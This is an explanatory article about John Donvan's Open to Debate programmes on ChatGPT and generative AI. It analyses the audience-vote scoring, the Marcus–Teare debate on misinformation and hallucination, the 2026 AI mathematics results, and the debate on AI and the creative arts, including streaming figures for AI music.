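# John Donvan's Open to Debate programmes on ChatGPT and generative AI

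## John Donvan, Open to Debate and the audience vote

John Donvan (born 1955) is an American journalist and the main moderator of Open to Debate, a nonprofit that stages debates on public questions for radio, podcast and video. He has moderated the debates since 2008, according to Open to Debate's *About Us* page. He became known at ABC News, where he was posted to Moscow, London, Jerusalem and Amman and was chief White House correspondent in the late 1990s. With Caren Zucker he wrote *In a Different Key*, a history of autism that was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize.

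The investor Robert Rosenkranz founded Open to Debate in New York in 2006 as Intelligence Squared U.S., the American branch of a London debating company. It changed its name in April 2023 to reflect a move towards open discussion, which it hoped would help counter political polarization. Rosenkranz still chairs it. In late 2026 Open to Debate said that it had held more than 350 debates and that more than 350 public radio stations carried its weekly hour-long programme.

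AI became a regular subject for the programme after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is an example of generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from large collections of existing work. It runs on a large language model, a system trained to predict the next word of a passage. After each prediction, the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely. The model answers a question by building a likely continuation piece by piece. This basic procedure does not check the continuation against the facts, so the model can produce a false statement, usually called a hallucination, in the same assured tone as a true one.

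### What Donvan is trying to do

In mid-May 2026 Donvan explained the programme's purpose to Brian Lehrer, a New York radio host who had moderated some of the early debates. In that interview, WNYC's *Featuring 'Open to Debate'*, he traced that purpose to Rosenkranz's worry about polarization. The hope was that listeners would find that people on the other side had honest reasons for their position, drawn from their own facts, premises and experience. Converting anybody was secondary. Donvan said that after twenty years he couldn't report that things in the country were better, and he thought most people felt they were worse. He claimed only that people who hear the debates come to see that the other side has honest reasons.

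Clips in the same broadcast give some idea of how he works. He opened a debate on gene editing by asking listeners to imagine a doctor warning them that their child would probably inherit a disease. He then summarised the critics' case and the supporters' case in one sentence each. In a debate on whether to separate art from the artist, the humorist Randy Cohen argued that an anti-Semite's dining table is still a good table. Donvan asked whether there were any circumstances in which Cohen would take his business elsewhere. Cohen conceded that he might, but said he didn't want a museum to make that choice for him. Donvan's question had moved the argument from whether bad conduct taints the work to the more useful question of who gets to decide.

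Donvan told Lehrer that many of the debates come down to trade-offs, and that a listener needs time to think about them afterwards. That is a little at odds with the format's best-known feature, naming a winner on the night.

### How a side wins

Open to Debate's classic format is the Oxford-style debate, modelled on the Oxford Union, a student debating society. Two teams of two argue over one precisely worded proposition. They give opening statements, question each other, take questions from the audience and give closing statements. Several of the AI debates use a smaller version with one speaker on each side. The organisation has also tried looser formats, including "Unresolved", in which up to five people debate several propositions and may change sides from one proposition to the next.

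The vote works like this:

1. Before the debate, each audience member votes for the proposition, against it, or undecided.
2. The debate takes place.
3. The audience votes again on the same proposition.
4. For each side, the organisers subtract the first share from the second. The side that has gained more wins.

In 2019, Donvan moderated a debate that shows the effect of this rule. Project Debater, an AI system built by IBM, faced Harish Natarajan, a champion human debater, on the motion "We should subsidize preschool". According to MPR News (2019), the machine argued for the motion and Natarajan against it, and both sides received the topic only fifteen minutes beforehand. Project Debater, which was not a chatbot like ChatGPT, searched a huge store of published articles for relevant claims and evidence and assembled them into a speech. The audience voted as follows.

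| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For subsidies (Project Debater) | 79% | 62% | −17 points |
| Against subsidies (Natarajan) | 13% | 30% | +17 points |
| Undecided | 8% | 8% | 0 |

Natarajan won, although twice as many people in the audience disagreed with him as agreed at the end of the evening. His win did not mean that the audience had turned against preschool subsidies, and anyone who read only the "After" column would think the machine had beaten him comfortably.

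A speaker can also win without converting any opponents, by persuading most of the undecided. Both sides may gain in that case, and the side with the larger gain wins.

### What the vote measures

An analyst working with Chayenne Polimedio examined the votes in the programme's first 119 debates, in an article on Open to Debate's own site. The analyst excluded undecided voters and compared each side's share of the remaining votes before and after the debate. On average the winning side gained 10.3 percentage points. Gains were notably larger in science and technology debates, with a median of 15.3 points against 7.6 for politics. The article suggests that this is because audiences know less about technical subjects beforehand and have fewer party cues to guide them. By the same measure Natarajan gained about 18 points, which is a large win but not an extraordinary one. The largest swing in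 the set was 46 points, for the motion "Men Are Finished".

The other finding, which matters more for interpreting an AI debate, is that positions that started out popular tended to lose support and unpopular ones tended to gain it. The article takes this to mean that an apparent consensus is often illusory. That may be so, but some of the pattern would appear simply because a popular side has more people to lose. If Natarajan and the machine had been equally persuasive, and 26 per cent of each side's supporters had switched to the other, the machine would have lost about 20 points of its 79 and Natarajan about 3 of his 13. That gives a net shift of 17 points to Natarajan, which matches the actual result. The published totals can't distinguish this from a vote in which 17 per cent of the audience switched to him and nobody switched the other way.

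The pattern was strongest on science and technology and much weaker on politics and economics, which is roughly what one would expect if fewer people switch sides on political questions. So the direction of the shift is weak evidence of who argued better when an audience arrives mostly hopeful about AI and leaves somewhat less hopeful, or arrives worried and leaves calmer. It is harder for a side that is already popular to gain ground.

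Opposite switches also cancel out, which helps to explain why Donvan's own figure sounds so much larger. He told WNYC that much of the time up to a third of the audience would change their minds. If 20 per cent of a hall moves one way and 13 per cent moves the other, a third of the people have changed their minds, but the score shows a swing of 7 points. The share who changed their minds is the better measure for the programme's stated purpose, getting people to listen, but the before-and-after totals aren't enough to calculate it, because each person's first vote has to be matched with their second.

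The people who vote chose to spend an evening hearing a structured argument, so nobody should treat them as a sample of the public. The article on the 119 debates acknowledges this about its own data, but still describes the results as encouraging because they suggest that opinion can move when both sides get an equal hearing.

Even with a perfect sample, the audience vote would measure persuasion rather than truth. Donvan argued to Lehrer that a debater who faces an opponent has to "bring reality" or lose. This argument has some merit, since an opponent can expose a false claim. But when the analyst asked Rosenkranz what works, he answered that the best debaters "combine intellectually compelling arguments with an emotional appeal", and an emotional appeal can change votes without making a prediction more likely to come true. Many of the AI questions are predictions, such as whether an investment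 bubble will burst, which the audience can't check at the time of the debate.

### The vote goes away and comes back

The programme ran without a vote for some years. Donvan said this was mainly because of the pandemic, when there was no live audience and the producers experimented with holding just the debate. He acknowledged that there were arguments for continuing without a vote, but the producers missed the data, the energy, and the potential friction between debaters who were competing for something. He told Lehrer that they had now reinstituted the vote.

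He didn't say when voting returned, so his remark shows only that it had done so by the middle of May 2026, after most of the AI debates had taken place. The programme's published descriptions of its 2025 and 2026 AI episodes name the speakers and the sides but give no vote totals. The presence of a live audience doesn't show that a vote was held, because people can attend a debate without voting on it. A result for any AI debate from these years is therefore available only where somebody has published the figures.

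### The AI debates

Donvan recalled a debate about ten years earlier on whether to trust AI, after which "a lot of years went by" before AI became hot news. His account omits the Project Debater evening in 2019 and the September 2022 debate "Will AI Do More Harm Than Good?", which the organisation held under its old name. That was its last debate on AI before ChatGPT came out about two months later. Its first debate on the chatbot asked nearly the same question, with "ChatGPT" in place of "AI".

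Besides two debates on AI in art and entertainment, the programmes since then include:

- **2023.** Will ChatGPT do more harm than good? The speakers were the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the technology entrepreneur Keith Teare.
- **May 2025.** Should there be controls on the advanced chips that China can get for AI?
- **10 June 2025, released on 29 July.** Could dating an AI be better than dating a human? The psychologist Thao Ha said yes, and Justin Garcia, scientific adviser to the dating company Match.com, said no. Open to Debate lists the journalist Nayeema Raza as moderator, so this is not one of Donvan's.
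- **3 October 2025.** Should a human or an AI make the decision to kill in war? Elliot Ackerman, a former Marine officer, and Laura Walker McDonald of the Red Cross argued for the human. Michael Horowitz, a scholar of military technology, and Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argued for AI.
- **7 November 2025.** Is Europe too late to compete in the "chip war", the contest to make the most powerful AI chips? Caroline Hyde of Bloomberg Television moderated.
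- **25 February 2026, released on 6 March.** Will AI make work obsolete? This was a live debate in Washington, in the series Open to Debate's *The Hopkins Forum*.
- **16 April 2026.** Open to Debate's *Will the AI Bubble Burst?* set Ryan Cummings, an economic policy specialist at Stanford, who said yes, against the venture capitalist Magnus Grimeland, who said no.
- **6 November 2026.** Should we stop trusting AI agents with our information? An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for its user, often with access to accounts and files. The speakers were Meredith Whittaker, who became president of the messaging service Signal in 2022, and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission.

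Events overtook the debate on killing in war fastest. Its first title, "Wartime Kill Switch: Human or AI?", was odd, because a kill switch ordinarily stops a machine and the argument was about who should decide to fire. The side for human control relied on moral reasoning, empathy and legal accountability. Its opponents answered that machines can decide faster, more precisely and with less emotion, and might therefore prove more humane. In April 2026 Open to Debate reran the episode as "Wartime Kill Decisions", with a new introduction. By then the United States, Israel and Iran had fought a war in which, according to that introduction, both sides made heavy use of drones and AI-driven targeting.

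## Gary Marcus and Keith Teare on whether ChatGPT would do more harm than good

Open to Debate released its first programme on ChatGPT on 24 February 2023, twelve weeks after the chatbot came out. Donvan moderated, with one speaker on each side. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued that ChatGPT would do more harm than good. He had also founded a machine-learning company and sold it to Uber. Keith Teare, a British technology entrepreneur who ran the investment company SignalRank and wrote a weekly technology newsletter, argued the opposite. Marcus took the same side a month later in Munk Debates' *ChatGPT Debate* (2023), part of a separate Canadian series.

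In the show notes to Open to Debate's *Will ChatGPT Do More Harm Than Good?* (2023), the organisers listed the critics' fears as job losses, disinformation and a slow weakening of people's ability to reason and write. They listed the chatbot's benefits as its usefulness to organisations, its versatility and the range of data behind it. The harms are possible effects on society, while the benefits are mostly features of a product, so somebody still had to argue that those features would do people good.

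Open to Debate announced the debate in a newsletter signed "ChatGPT", whose supposed author was "thrilled" to be the subject and curious to hear what the experts would make of it. This was a joke, but Marcus worries about software being presented in ways that invite people to imagine a mind behind it, as the newsletter did on a small scale. According to the newsletter, Marcus would warn about racist and sexist output and disinformation, and Teare would argue that a system able to process vast amounts of data could help with problems in healthcare and the environment.

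### What remains of the exchange

There seems to be no full transcript of the debate. The longest written record is a comment under Open to Debate's video, in which a viewer typed out about two minutes from the middle. The wording may not be exact, and the passage is an unfriendly choice, since the viewer thought Teare was doing badly and apparently hadn't watched the rest. Marcus explained his case in long interviews that year, but very little of Teare's argument from the time survives outside those two minutes.

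Judging from Donvan's questions, Marcus called ChatGPT a threat to democracy in his opening, partly because people find its calm, logical and authoritative voice easy to trust. Another viewer, responding to the first six minutes, took Marcus to be warning about terrible medical advice, and objected that friends and health websites give bad advice too.

When Donvan asked him to answer the charge about democracy, Teare compared it to the claim that people with right-wing views are a threat to democracy. Both claims, he thought, assume that a democracy can't cope with a wide range of opinion, including conspiracy theories and lies. As an example, he cited an online theory that, because he was a left-wing activist as a student, his whole business career has been a secret pursuit of revolution. He said lies like that were around before ChatGPT, which learned from what people had written, both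 good and bad. If something threatened democracy, Teare said, human beings were the cause.

Donvan then clarified that Marcus worried people hearing such a trustworthy voice might feel no need to check what it told them. Teare agreed. He said he wouldn't use ChatGPT to analyse the news or to write an essay on Hobbes and Locke, but he thought people were clever enough to tell its good uses from its bad ones.

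The follow-up question was a good one because it changed what Teare had to defend. His first answer was about whether a society can survive lies in circulation. After the follow-up, he was relying on individual users to know when to be suspicious, though he had just accepted that the chatbot's manner might stop them. He could still have been right if people learn from experience which answers to distrust, but he needed evidence that they learn quickly enough, and he gives none in the surviving passage.

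There seems to be no surviving written record of the later rebuttals and closing statements. Open to Debate (2023) published no audience result with the recording, which came out in years when the programme rarely held votes. The newsletter only invited listeners to ask themselves which side they were on. One commenter declared Marcus the winner "hands down", but a handful of comments under a video is too few to show how the audience judged the debate.

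### Whether a system that predicts text understands anything

Marcus gave the fullest account of his view at the time in Lux Capital's *Gary Marcus on AI and ChatGPT*, a podcast interview from early 2023. He said people didn't realise that truth was "orthogonal" to how the system was built. If asked for somebody's biography, ChatGPT will name a plausible university that the person never attended. The chemist Lee Cronin found that it invented references and credited him with research in branches of chemistry he had never worked in, some of which barely existed. Marcus didn't call this lying, since the system doesn't intend to fool anyone. He compared it to compressing a file so heavily that details are lost and the software has to guess them when it reopens the file.

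Marcus's deeper objection goes back to experiments he published in 1998. He recently described one of them to the physicist Brian Greene in World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*. He had trained a small neural network, an ancestor of today's language models, to return whatever number he gave it. He wrote the numbers in binary and trained the network on odd ones. It handled most odd numbers it hadn't seen before but failed on even numbers.

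In binary, every odd number ends in 1, so a network trained only on odd numbers can get every example right by copying the other digits and always putting 1 at the end. A person shown the same examples would probably guess the rule "repeat the number" and apply it to even numbers too. Marcus concluded that such networks generalise well to cases that resemble their training data but badly to cases outside it. He has argued ever since for hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic AI (software that follows explicit rules).

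Teare doesn't claim that the machine understands either. His more recent views appear in Andrew Keen's *Can Keith Teare Convince Jonathan Rauch That AI Is Benign?*, a summary of a conversation with Rauch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution. Teare calls AI a word-counting machine that is no cleverer than a calculator, and describes talk of its awareness or plans as mythology. Marcus told Greene it was "absolutely ludicrous" to suggest that current language models might be conscious. The two men therefore hold much the same view of what goes on inside the machine but disagree about what follows from it.

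Teare concludes that something with no plans of its own isn't dangerous, and that the danger comes from the people who use it. Marcus thinks a mindless system can be dangerous because people mistake it for a mind. He calls this the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by matching keywords and fooled some people. Teare's comparison with a calculator is a poor one. People can safely stop checking a calculator because it gets its sums right, but they still need to check a chatbot, whose wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones.

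Recent results in mathematics challenge both men's low opinion of the technology. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One concerns a set of points in which every pair is joined by a line and each line has one of *k* colours. With two colours, six points are always enough to force a triangle whose sides are all the same colour, but five are not. The problem is how fast the number of points needed grows as colours are added. The AI proved that it grows superexponentially, which means that it eventually exceeds any fixed number, such as 10 or 1,000, raised to the power *k*. The Cambridge mathematician Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, wrote that he hadn't necessarily expected to see this solved in his lifetime.

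Gowers still doubted that the models were better than people at every part of mathematics. He reasoned that if they were, they would have produced many more results, because they work so fast. Eight weeks later OpenAI released another batch, 372 papers according to the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*. Gowers had predicted that his post would soon be out of date, and the new batch made it so on this point.

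These results are hard to reconcile with Marcus's description of such systems in early 2023 as "really quite dumb". He also said then that approximating something is different from solving it, which is true, but a correct proof of an open problem is a solution. The model could not have reproduced an existing proof, because nobody had written one down.

Marcus's response to the October release was more cautious. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he allowed that the new system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks). He wrote that it might instead have no generality at all and just be a clever use of artificial training data and Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. He complained that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the system's design, its training or how often it failed.

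The complaint about failures is fair, because a system that produces 372 good papers from 400 attempts is very different from one that needs 40,000. The point about Lean matters even more for the question that Marcus and Teare debated. In mathematics, a checker like Lean can reject a bad answer before anybody sees it, and a model can practise against that checker millions of times. Nothing comparable exists for a medical question or a rumour about an election, so success in mathematics doesn't guarantee reliability there.

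Marcus told Greene that most of the recent progress had come from conventional software wrapped around the language model, and he counts that software as the symbolic half of the hybrid he has long recommended. If the mathematical system works that way, he was right about the design but much too pessimistic about how soon the results would come. OpenAI has not disclosed enough for anyone to tell how much each part contributed.

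None of this settles whether the machine understands the mathematics, and mathematicians disagree about whether proving theorems is the right test. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) begins with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. What Bessis considers his own second-best theorem takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right, but getting those right had drained him, and a count of theorems proved would miss most of that effort.

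Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October papers. One contains a faster method for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but the improvement is so slight that he doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. He has no doubt that human mathematicians could do new things with the ideas once they understood them, and he sees that as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre. He adds that people could also leave the understanding to AI. On that view, understanding an idea means being able to use it somewhere new, and researchers can test a machine for that without first deciding whether anything is going on in its mind.

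People who use the models every day tend to describe something in between. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the Paris mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes letting them attempt main theorems as well as minor steps, which has helped him make progress on a good deal of neglected work. When a model produces a promising argument, he asks two or three others to attack it, then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat agreement among the models as conclusive. This is close to the careful use Teare had in mind in 2023, but Idrissi is a professional who can read the proof.

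Open to Debate's later AI programmes have mostly dealt with particular uses and consequences, and it doesn't seem to have staged a debate on whether language models are intelligent. The Computer History Museum held one in 2025. In *Parrots vs. Sparks*, the museum's account of the debate, the AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck, who was arguing for the models, accepted that benchmarks don't show understanding. He suggested asking whether a chatbot had helped you to understand more. That question is useful, but it doesn't settle whether the models are intelligent.

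### Whether cheap falsehood would damage public information

Teare told Donvan that lies had always existed. Marcus agreed, but argued that language models made them cheaper to produce. In the Lux Capital interview he distinguished retail falsehood, such as one person writing one untrue blog post, from wholesale falsehood. Suppose somebody wants to turn people against vaccines. They ask a language model with weak safeguards for a story about vaccine failures, complete with references. It invents an article in a leading medical journal which found that only 2 per cent of people benefited. When asked again, it cites a different journal and a figure of 4 per cent. A short script can repeat this to produce a hundred stories within a few minutes. Most will find few readers, but if millions of copies go out, Marcus said, some will catch on. He expected this to help fascism and make search engines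 less useful.

Teare's reply about sensible users doesn't answer this argument. Someone who reads an invented vaccine story on an ordinary-looking website hasn't chosen to use ChatGPT and may not realise that a machine wrote it, so knowing which tasks suit a chatbot doesn't protect them.

Teare's point about resilience is stronger, because Marcus showed that false stories would become cheap to make but not that people would believe many more of them. Attention is limited, so the hundredth version of a vaccine story mostly competes with the other ninety-nine. A liar who already has a large audience may gain very little from writing faster. Marcus partly conceded this when he said that fewer people would listen to a story that didn't come from somebody like the podcaster Joe Rogan.

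Marcus had a stronger case about the chatbots' own mistakes. In GZERO Media's *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*, a 2023 interview, he called language models "special in their unreliability". That September, in GZERO Media's *Is it possible to create artificial intelligence that doesn't lie?*, he thought a system free of hallucinations was a long way off because developers had put too much money into the existing approach to switch easily.

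In August 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on ten false claims circulating online. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from somebody trying to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim 35 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent a year earlier.

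That apparent doubling is partly due to the chatbots no longer declining to answer. In 2024 they gave no answer to 31 per cent of the prompts, and in 2025 they answered every one. Among the prompts they answered, the false share rose from about 26 to 35 per cent. The share of all prompts that got a correct rebuttal also rose, from 51 to 65 per cent. NewsGuard picked claims that were already spreading, and a third of its prompts were written as if by a propagandist, so 35 per cent is far from the error rate an ordinary user would meet. The test also predates the models of 2026.

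The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, explain why, and rate their confidence in it. Some then had a three-round written conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to argue against the theory by addressing the person's own reasons. Others chatted with it about something unrelated. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 per cent on average among those who argued with the model, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

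Teare could reasonably take some comfort from this, because people who believed a conspiracy theory listened to evidence when a chatbot patiently presented it. But the study also supports the premise behind Marcus's fear, that a fluent, confident machine can change what people think. The researchers had told this chatbot to argue against conspiracy theories, and a propagandist could tell one to promote them.

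### Whether the gains outweigh the harm

Marcus thought ChatGPT could be useful. He told Lux Capital that its best use was writing computer code, because programmers spend much of their working lives finding mistakes and are well placed to catch the ones it makes. Journalists who use it to write articles are less familiar with its kinds of error. This is close to Teare's position that the tool suits some jobs and not others, but the two men differed over how many people would use it only where they could check the results.

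Teare's larger claim, at least in the newsletter's version, was that the technology would help with healthcare and the environment. That depends more on what AI can do in general than on the chatbot of February 2023, so a listener could accept it and still think releasing ChatGPT to everyone was a mistake. Marcus's case had the opposite weakness. Much of it rested on faults in an early product, and Teare's side would have disputed his belief that those faults were built in.

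Marcus predicted that 2023 would be the first year in which a death could be attributed to a language model. He imagined someone following bad advice, or falling in love with a chatbot and feeling rejected. He said he had little doubt that such a death would happen, and that the question was whether anyone would know. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man who had spent about six weeks confiding in a chatbot called Eliza. His widow held the chatbot responsible.

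Danny Crichton, who was interviewing him, added that if a user has a one in ten million chance of dying this way and there are ten million users, one of them will die. One is the expected number of deaths, and the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent, but Crichton is right that rare harms become likely with enough users. Rare benefits do too, since a chatbot that very occasionally persuades somebody to see a doctor in time will also save a life if enough people use it. A large number of users therefore doesn't show whether the harms outweigh the benefits, and neither man seems to have estimated the totals.

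Marcus told Greene that he had seen at once that ChatGPT would hallucinate and spread misinformation, but that he had made one big mistake. He hadn't expected it to become so popular, because he underestimated the ELIZA effect. This is odd, since he and Ernie Davis had described the effect in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*. His explanation also leaves out a simpler one, that many people found the chatbot useful despite its mistakes.

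Teare remains an optimist. In their conversation, Rauch listed worries including political upheaval, damage to mental health and malicious users. Teare accepted that jobs would be seriously disrupted in the short term, and still held that the dangers come from people. He shared Rauch's greatest worry, that people would handle the technology irresponsibly. This is awkward for him, because in 2023 he told Donvan that people were clever enough to use it well.

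## Whether AI will ruin the creative arts

Donvan opened Open to Debate's *Will AI Kill the Future of the Creative Arts?* (8 December 2023) with his own experience. *The Atlantic* had reported that Meta was using nearly 170,000 books to train a language model, and Donvan found his book *In a Different Key* on the list. He said he was still working out how he felt about this. It gave him a small stake in the argument, and he was right to mention it before the debaters spoke.

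Jonathan Taplin argued that AI will ruin the creative arts. He had been a tour manager for Bob Dylan, produced Martin Scorsese's film *Mean Streets* and directed the Annenberg Innovation Lab at the University of Southern California. Rebecca Fiebrink, who argued that it will not, is a trained musician with a doctorate in computer science, and a professor of creative computing at the University of the Arts London.

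"Kill" here could mean that AI fills the world with worse art, or that it stops artists earning a living. Taplin's reason for joining the debate shows that artists can lose their income even when their work is as good as ever. Levon Helm, the drummer of The Band, lived well on royalties for years. By Taplin's account, the file-sharing service Napster ended that income in 2000, the year Helm got throat cancer, and he couldn't pay for his treatment. But paying artists doesn't guarantee good art. Taplin thought 80 to 90 per cent of popular culture was already formulaic, and in 2023 paid human artists were making nearly all of it.

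### Whether the art would be worse

Taplin, arguing the yes side, mainly argued that AI lacks originality. He said that genius moves society forward and that AI can't conceive of an original idea because it only remixes what went into it. He said it would never produce "Like a Rolling Stone", and that if you asked it for a 1965 Dylan song against the Vietnam War, you'd get a bad imitation with banal lyrics. The programme's description gives the yes side a different argument, that AI art will always lack depth because AI has no human emotions or experience. Taplin barely used this argument. He came closest to it in his closing statement, where he imagined prehistoric people playing a bone flute to calm a friend with a broken leg.

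Fiebrink agreed straight away that AI wouldn't make great work on its own, but argued that people can do valuable things with it. She has built software that lets music teachers and therapists design instruments for disabled children. The adult gives the software examples of movements the child finds comfortable and the sound each should make, and it learns to connect them so that the child can play by moving. She also described the New York artist Stephanie Dinkins, who trained a system on oral histories from three generations of women in her family and put it inside a sculpture that gallery visitors can talk to.

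When Donvan asked Taplin about the idea that AI makes new kinds of art possible, Taplin brought up the Bored Apes, cartoon portraits that people traded as digital collectables in 2021. He called them machine-generated art and said their price had collapsed. The reply was weak because a program had assembled the Apes from features drawn by human artists, so they weren't made by generative AI, and because price doesn't show how good a picture is. That also applies to the AI-generated portrait that sold at Christie's for $432,500, which Open to Debate mentioned in its newsletter for the programme.

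Taplin made a stronger argument about photography. Fiebrink had told the story of the painter Paul Delaroche, who saw an early photograph in 1839 and supposedly declared painting dead. Painting went on to produce modern art, and photography became an art too. Taplin, who collects photographs, answered that a photographer still makes human decisions. He contrasted this with the approach of a man he had met at a conference, who wanted to teach children to make music by typing requests into Google's music generator. Fiebrink conceded that typing a request doesn't make anyone a musician, though she thought such toys could be fun for children and beginners.

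After that, Taplin and Fiebrink had little left to dispute in principle. He said he liked her example of an artist who makes pictures of imaginary animals, and she had no wish to defend fake Dylan songs. They still disagreed about how much AI work would be of each kind.

Donvan then asked whether the world's art would decay as machines took a larger part in making it. Taplin expected a huge amount of mediocre material. Fiebrink cited research suggesting that people are more creative when they explore more options, and said AI makes experiments a little faster and easier. Taplin replied that "great art is not efficient", and pointed out that the Dylan museum in Tulsa has ten handwritten drafts of "Like a Rolling Stone".

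Dylan's drafts support Fiebrink's argument more than Taplin's. Dylan evidently tried many versions, which Fiebrink says AI tools make easier. Writing each one out slowly by hand may have improved the song, but Taplin needed to argue that and didn't.

They also disagreed about mixing, the job of balancing the instruments and voices in a recording. Taplin called it folly to let AI do it, since even a beginner has views about whether the bass is too loud. When Donvan asked Fiebrink to restate her claim, she said only that AI can mix a record better than someone who knows nothing about mixing. Both can be right, because a beginner may hear that the bass is too loud without knowing how to fix it. By August 2026, her point about access was hard to dispute. Fortune's *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they're AI generated* (2026) describes technology that lets novices make professional-sounding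 songs in seconds.

Taplin's premise that AI can only remix no longer holds as a general claim after the mathematical proofs of 2026. It may still hold for art, since models have no equivalent of a proof checker to test whether a song they have written is great.

In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos tested whether 9,000 adults in eight countries could tell AI music from human music, in a survey for the French streaming service Deezer. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, an announcement for Deezer, reports that 97 per cent couldn't do so in a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. If passing meant classifying all three songs correctly, people who tossed a coin for each song would pass 12.5 per cent of the time. The pass rate of 3 per cent therefore suggests that many listeners took the AI songs for human ones, or said they didn't know. The test used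 only three songs, and Deezer benefits from the finding because it sells a tool for detecting AI music.

Even so, the result fits Taplin's lower opinion of popular music. If most of it follows a formula, a machine that has learned the formula will pass. The test can't show whether AI could write something as good as Dylan's best work, and it didn't measure which songs people preferred.

### Whether artists would still earn a living

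Chloe Stead of the art magazine *frieze*, one of three guest questioners, asked Taplin whether boredom with ChatGPT's writing might push human writers to do better. Donvan pressed him on this too, and Taplin said that beating AI was like "shooting fish in a barrel" and that his grandchild could do it. This is hard to reconcile with his fear that AI will make artists obsolete, unless the people who pay for art will accept worse work because it is cheap.

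Taplin said Marvel wanted to feed every screenplay it had ever paid for into a model. Someone would then write a three-paragraph outline and have a first draft within hours, instead of the studio paying a screenwriter $750,000 and waiting nine months. He also said studios wanted to pay an actor $750 for a single body scan and use it for ever, at first to fill the backgrounds of scenes. Extras would then lose the chance to be given a line by the director, which he said is how people get into the actors' union.

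Fiebrink thought AI couldn't replace most creative jobs, but she accepted that extras might be at risk and called for stronger labour protections. That same week, the Hollywood actors' union ratified a contract that requires studios to get an extra's consent before making or reusing a digital copy of them.

Donvan's best question was whether artists would still be able to develop if AI took over jobs like drawing advertisements, which Andy Warhol did before he made the work he is known for. Fiebrink said this was a real danger where AI competes with interns. She added that many of her students already have to take full-time paid work as soon as they graduate, so this way of developing was failing before AI. She didn't want companies to use AI as a "smokescreen" for taking more power, or to present the loss of jobs as inevitable.

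Her history of photography is more reassuring about the quality of art than about artists' pay, since art can thrive under a new technology while the people who used to make it lose their trade. She pointed out that nobody now worries about affording a portrait painter, because everyone has thousands of photographs on their phone. That is good for families and for photography, but it was presumably bad for portrait painters.

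Eileen Kinsella of Artnet, which covers the art market, asked which of the two meanings of "kill" Taplin had in mind. He said he mainly meant the economic one. He had a friend who ran an advertising agency and could imagine needing fewer creative directors in five to seven years, though somebody senior would still edit what the AI wrote. Taplin thought the value of everybody's work would fall. His main argument could therefore hold even if Fiebrink were right about everything she said on quality.

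### What has happened to musicians' income

Music is a good place to test this because Deezer has counted AI tracks since the beginning of 2025. Its detector looks for faint traces that music generators leave in the sound. It counts only fully AI-generated tracks, so it doesn't count a singer's recording that was mixed with AI. The figures therefore cover the kind of AI music that Taplin feared, but not most of the uses that Fiebrink recommended.

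Wendel put the number of AI-generated tracks uploaded to Deezer in October 2026 at nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Deezer's earlier announcements for November 2025 (Deezer, 2025), April 2026 (*AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*) and June 2026 (*AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*) show that the number had risen quickly. Dividing the daily number of AI tracks by their share of uploads gives a rough daily total, and subtracting the AI tracks from that total gives the number of other tracks.

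| | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| June 2026, at peak | 90,000 | 50% | about 90,000 |

The last column hardly changes. AI tracks have mostly added to other music rather than replaced it, and there is little sign so far that musicians have stopped releasing their own.

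Very few people listen to the AI tracks. They account for 1 to 3 per cent of streams on Deezer, and up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters upload tracks and have bots play them to collect royalties. They do this with human-made music too. Deezer put fraud at 8 per cent of all its streams in 2025, so AI tracks could account for at most about a third of the fraud.

The effect on musicians depends on how a service pays them. Spotify, Apple Music and several others use a pro rata system, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), which puts royalties into a common pool and divides them by each artist's share of the streams. If AI tracks get 3 per cent of the streams, everyone else's income falls by 3 per cent, assuming the pool stays the same size. Removing fraudulent streams first, as Deezer does, cuts the loss to about half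 a per cent at most, or around €5 for a musician who would have earned €1,000.

Deezer calls the effect of AI tracks on its artists minimal, but its platform is close to the best case for them. It keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists, so users seldom come across one by accident. AI acts can find an audience elsewhere. Fortune cites the Velvet Sundown, a fake band whose streams took off in 2025 and started an argument about disclosure. Streaming figures also don't measure the loss of the jobs that worried Taplin most, such as writing a tune for an advertising agency that now generates one instead.

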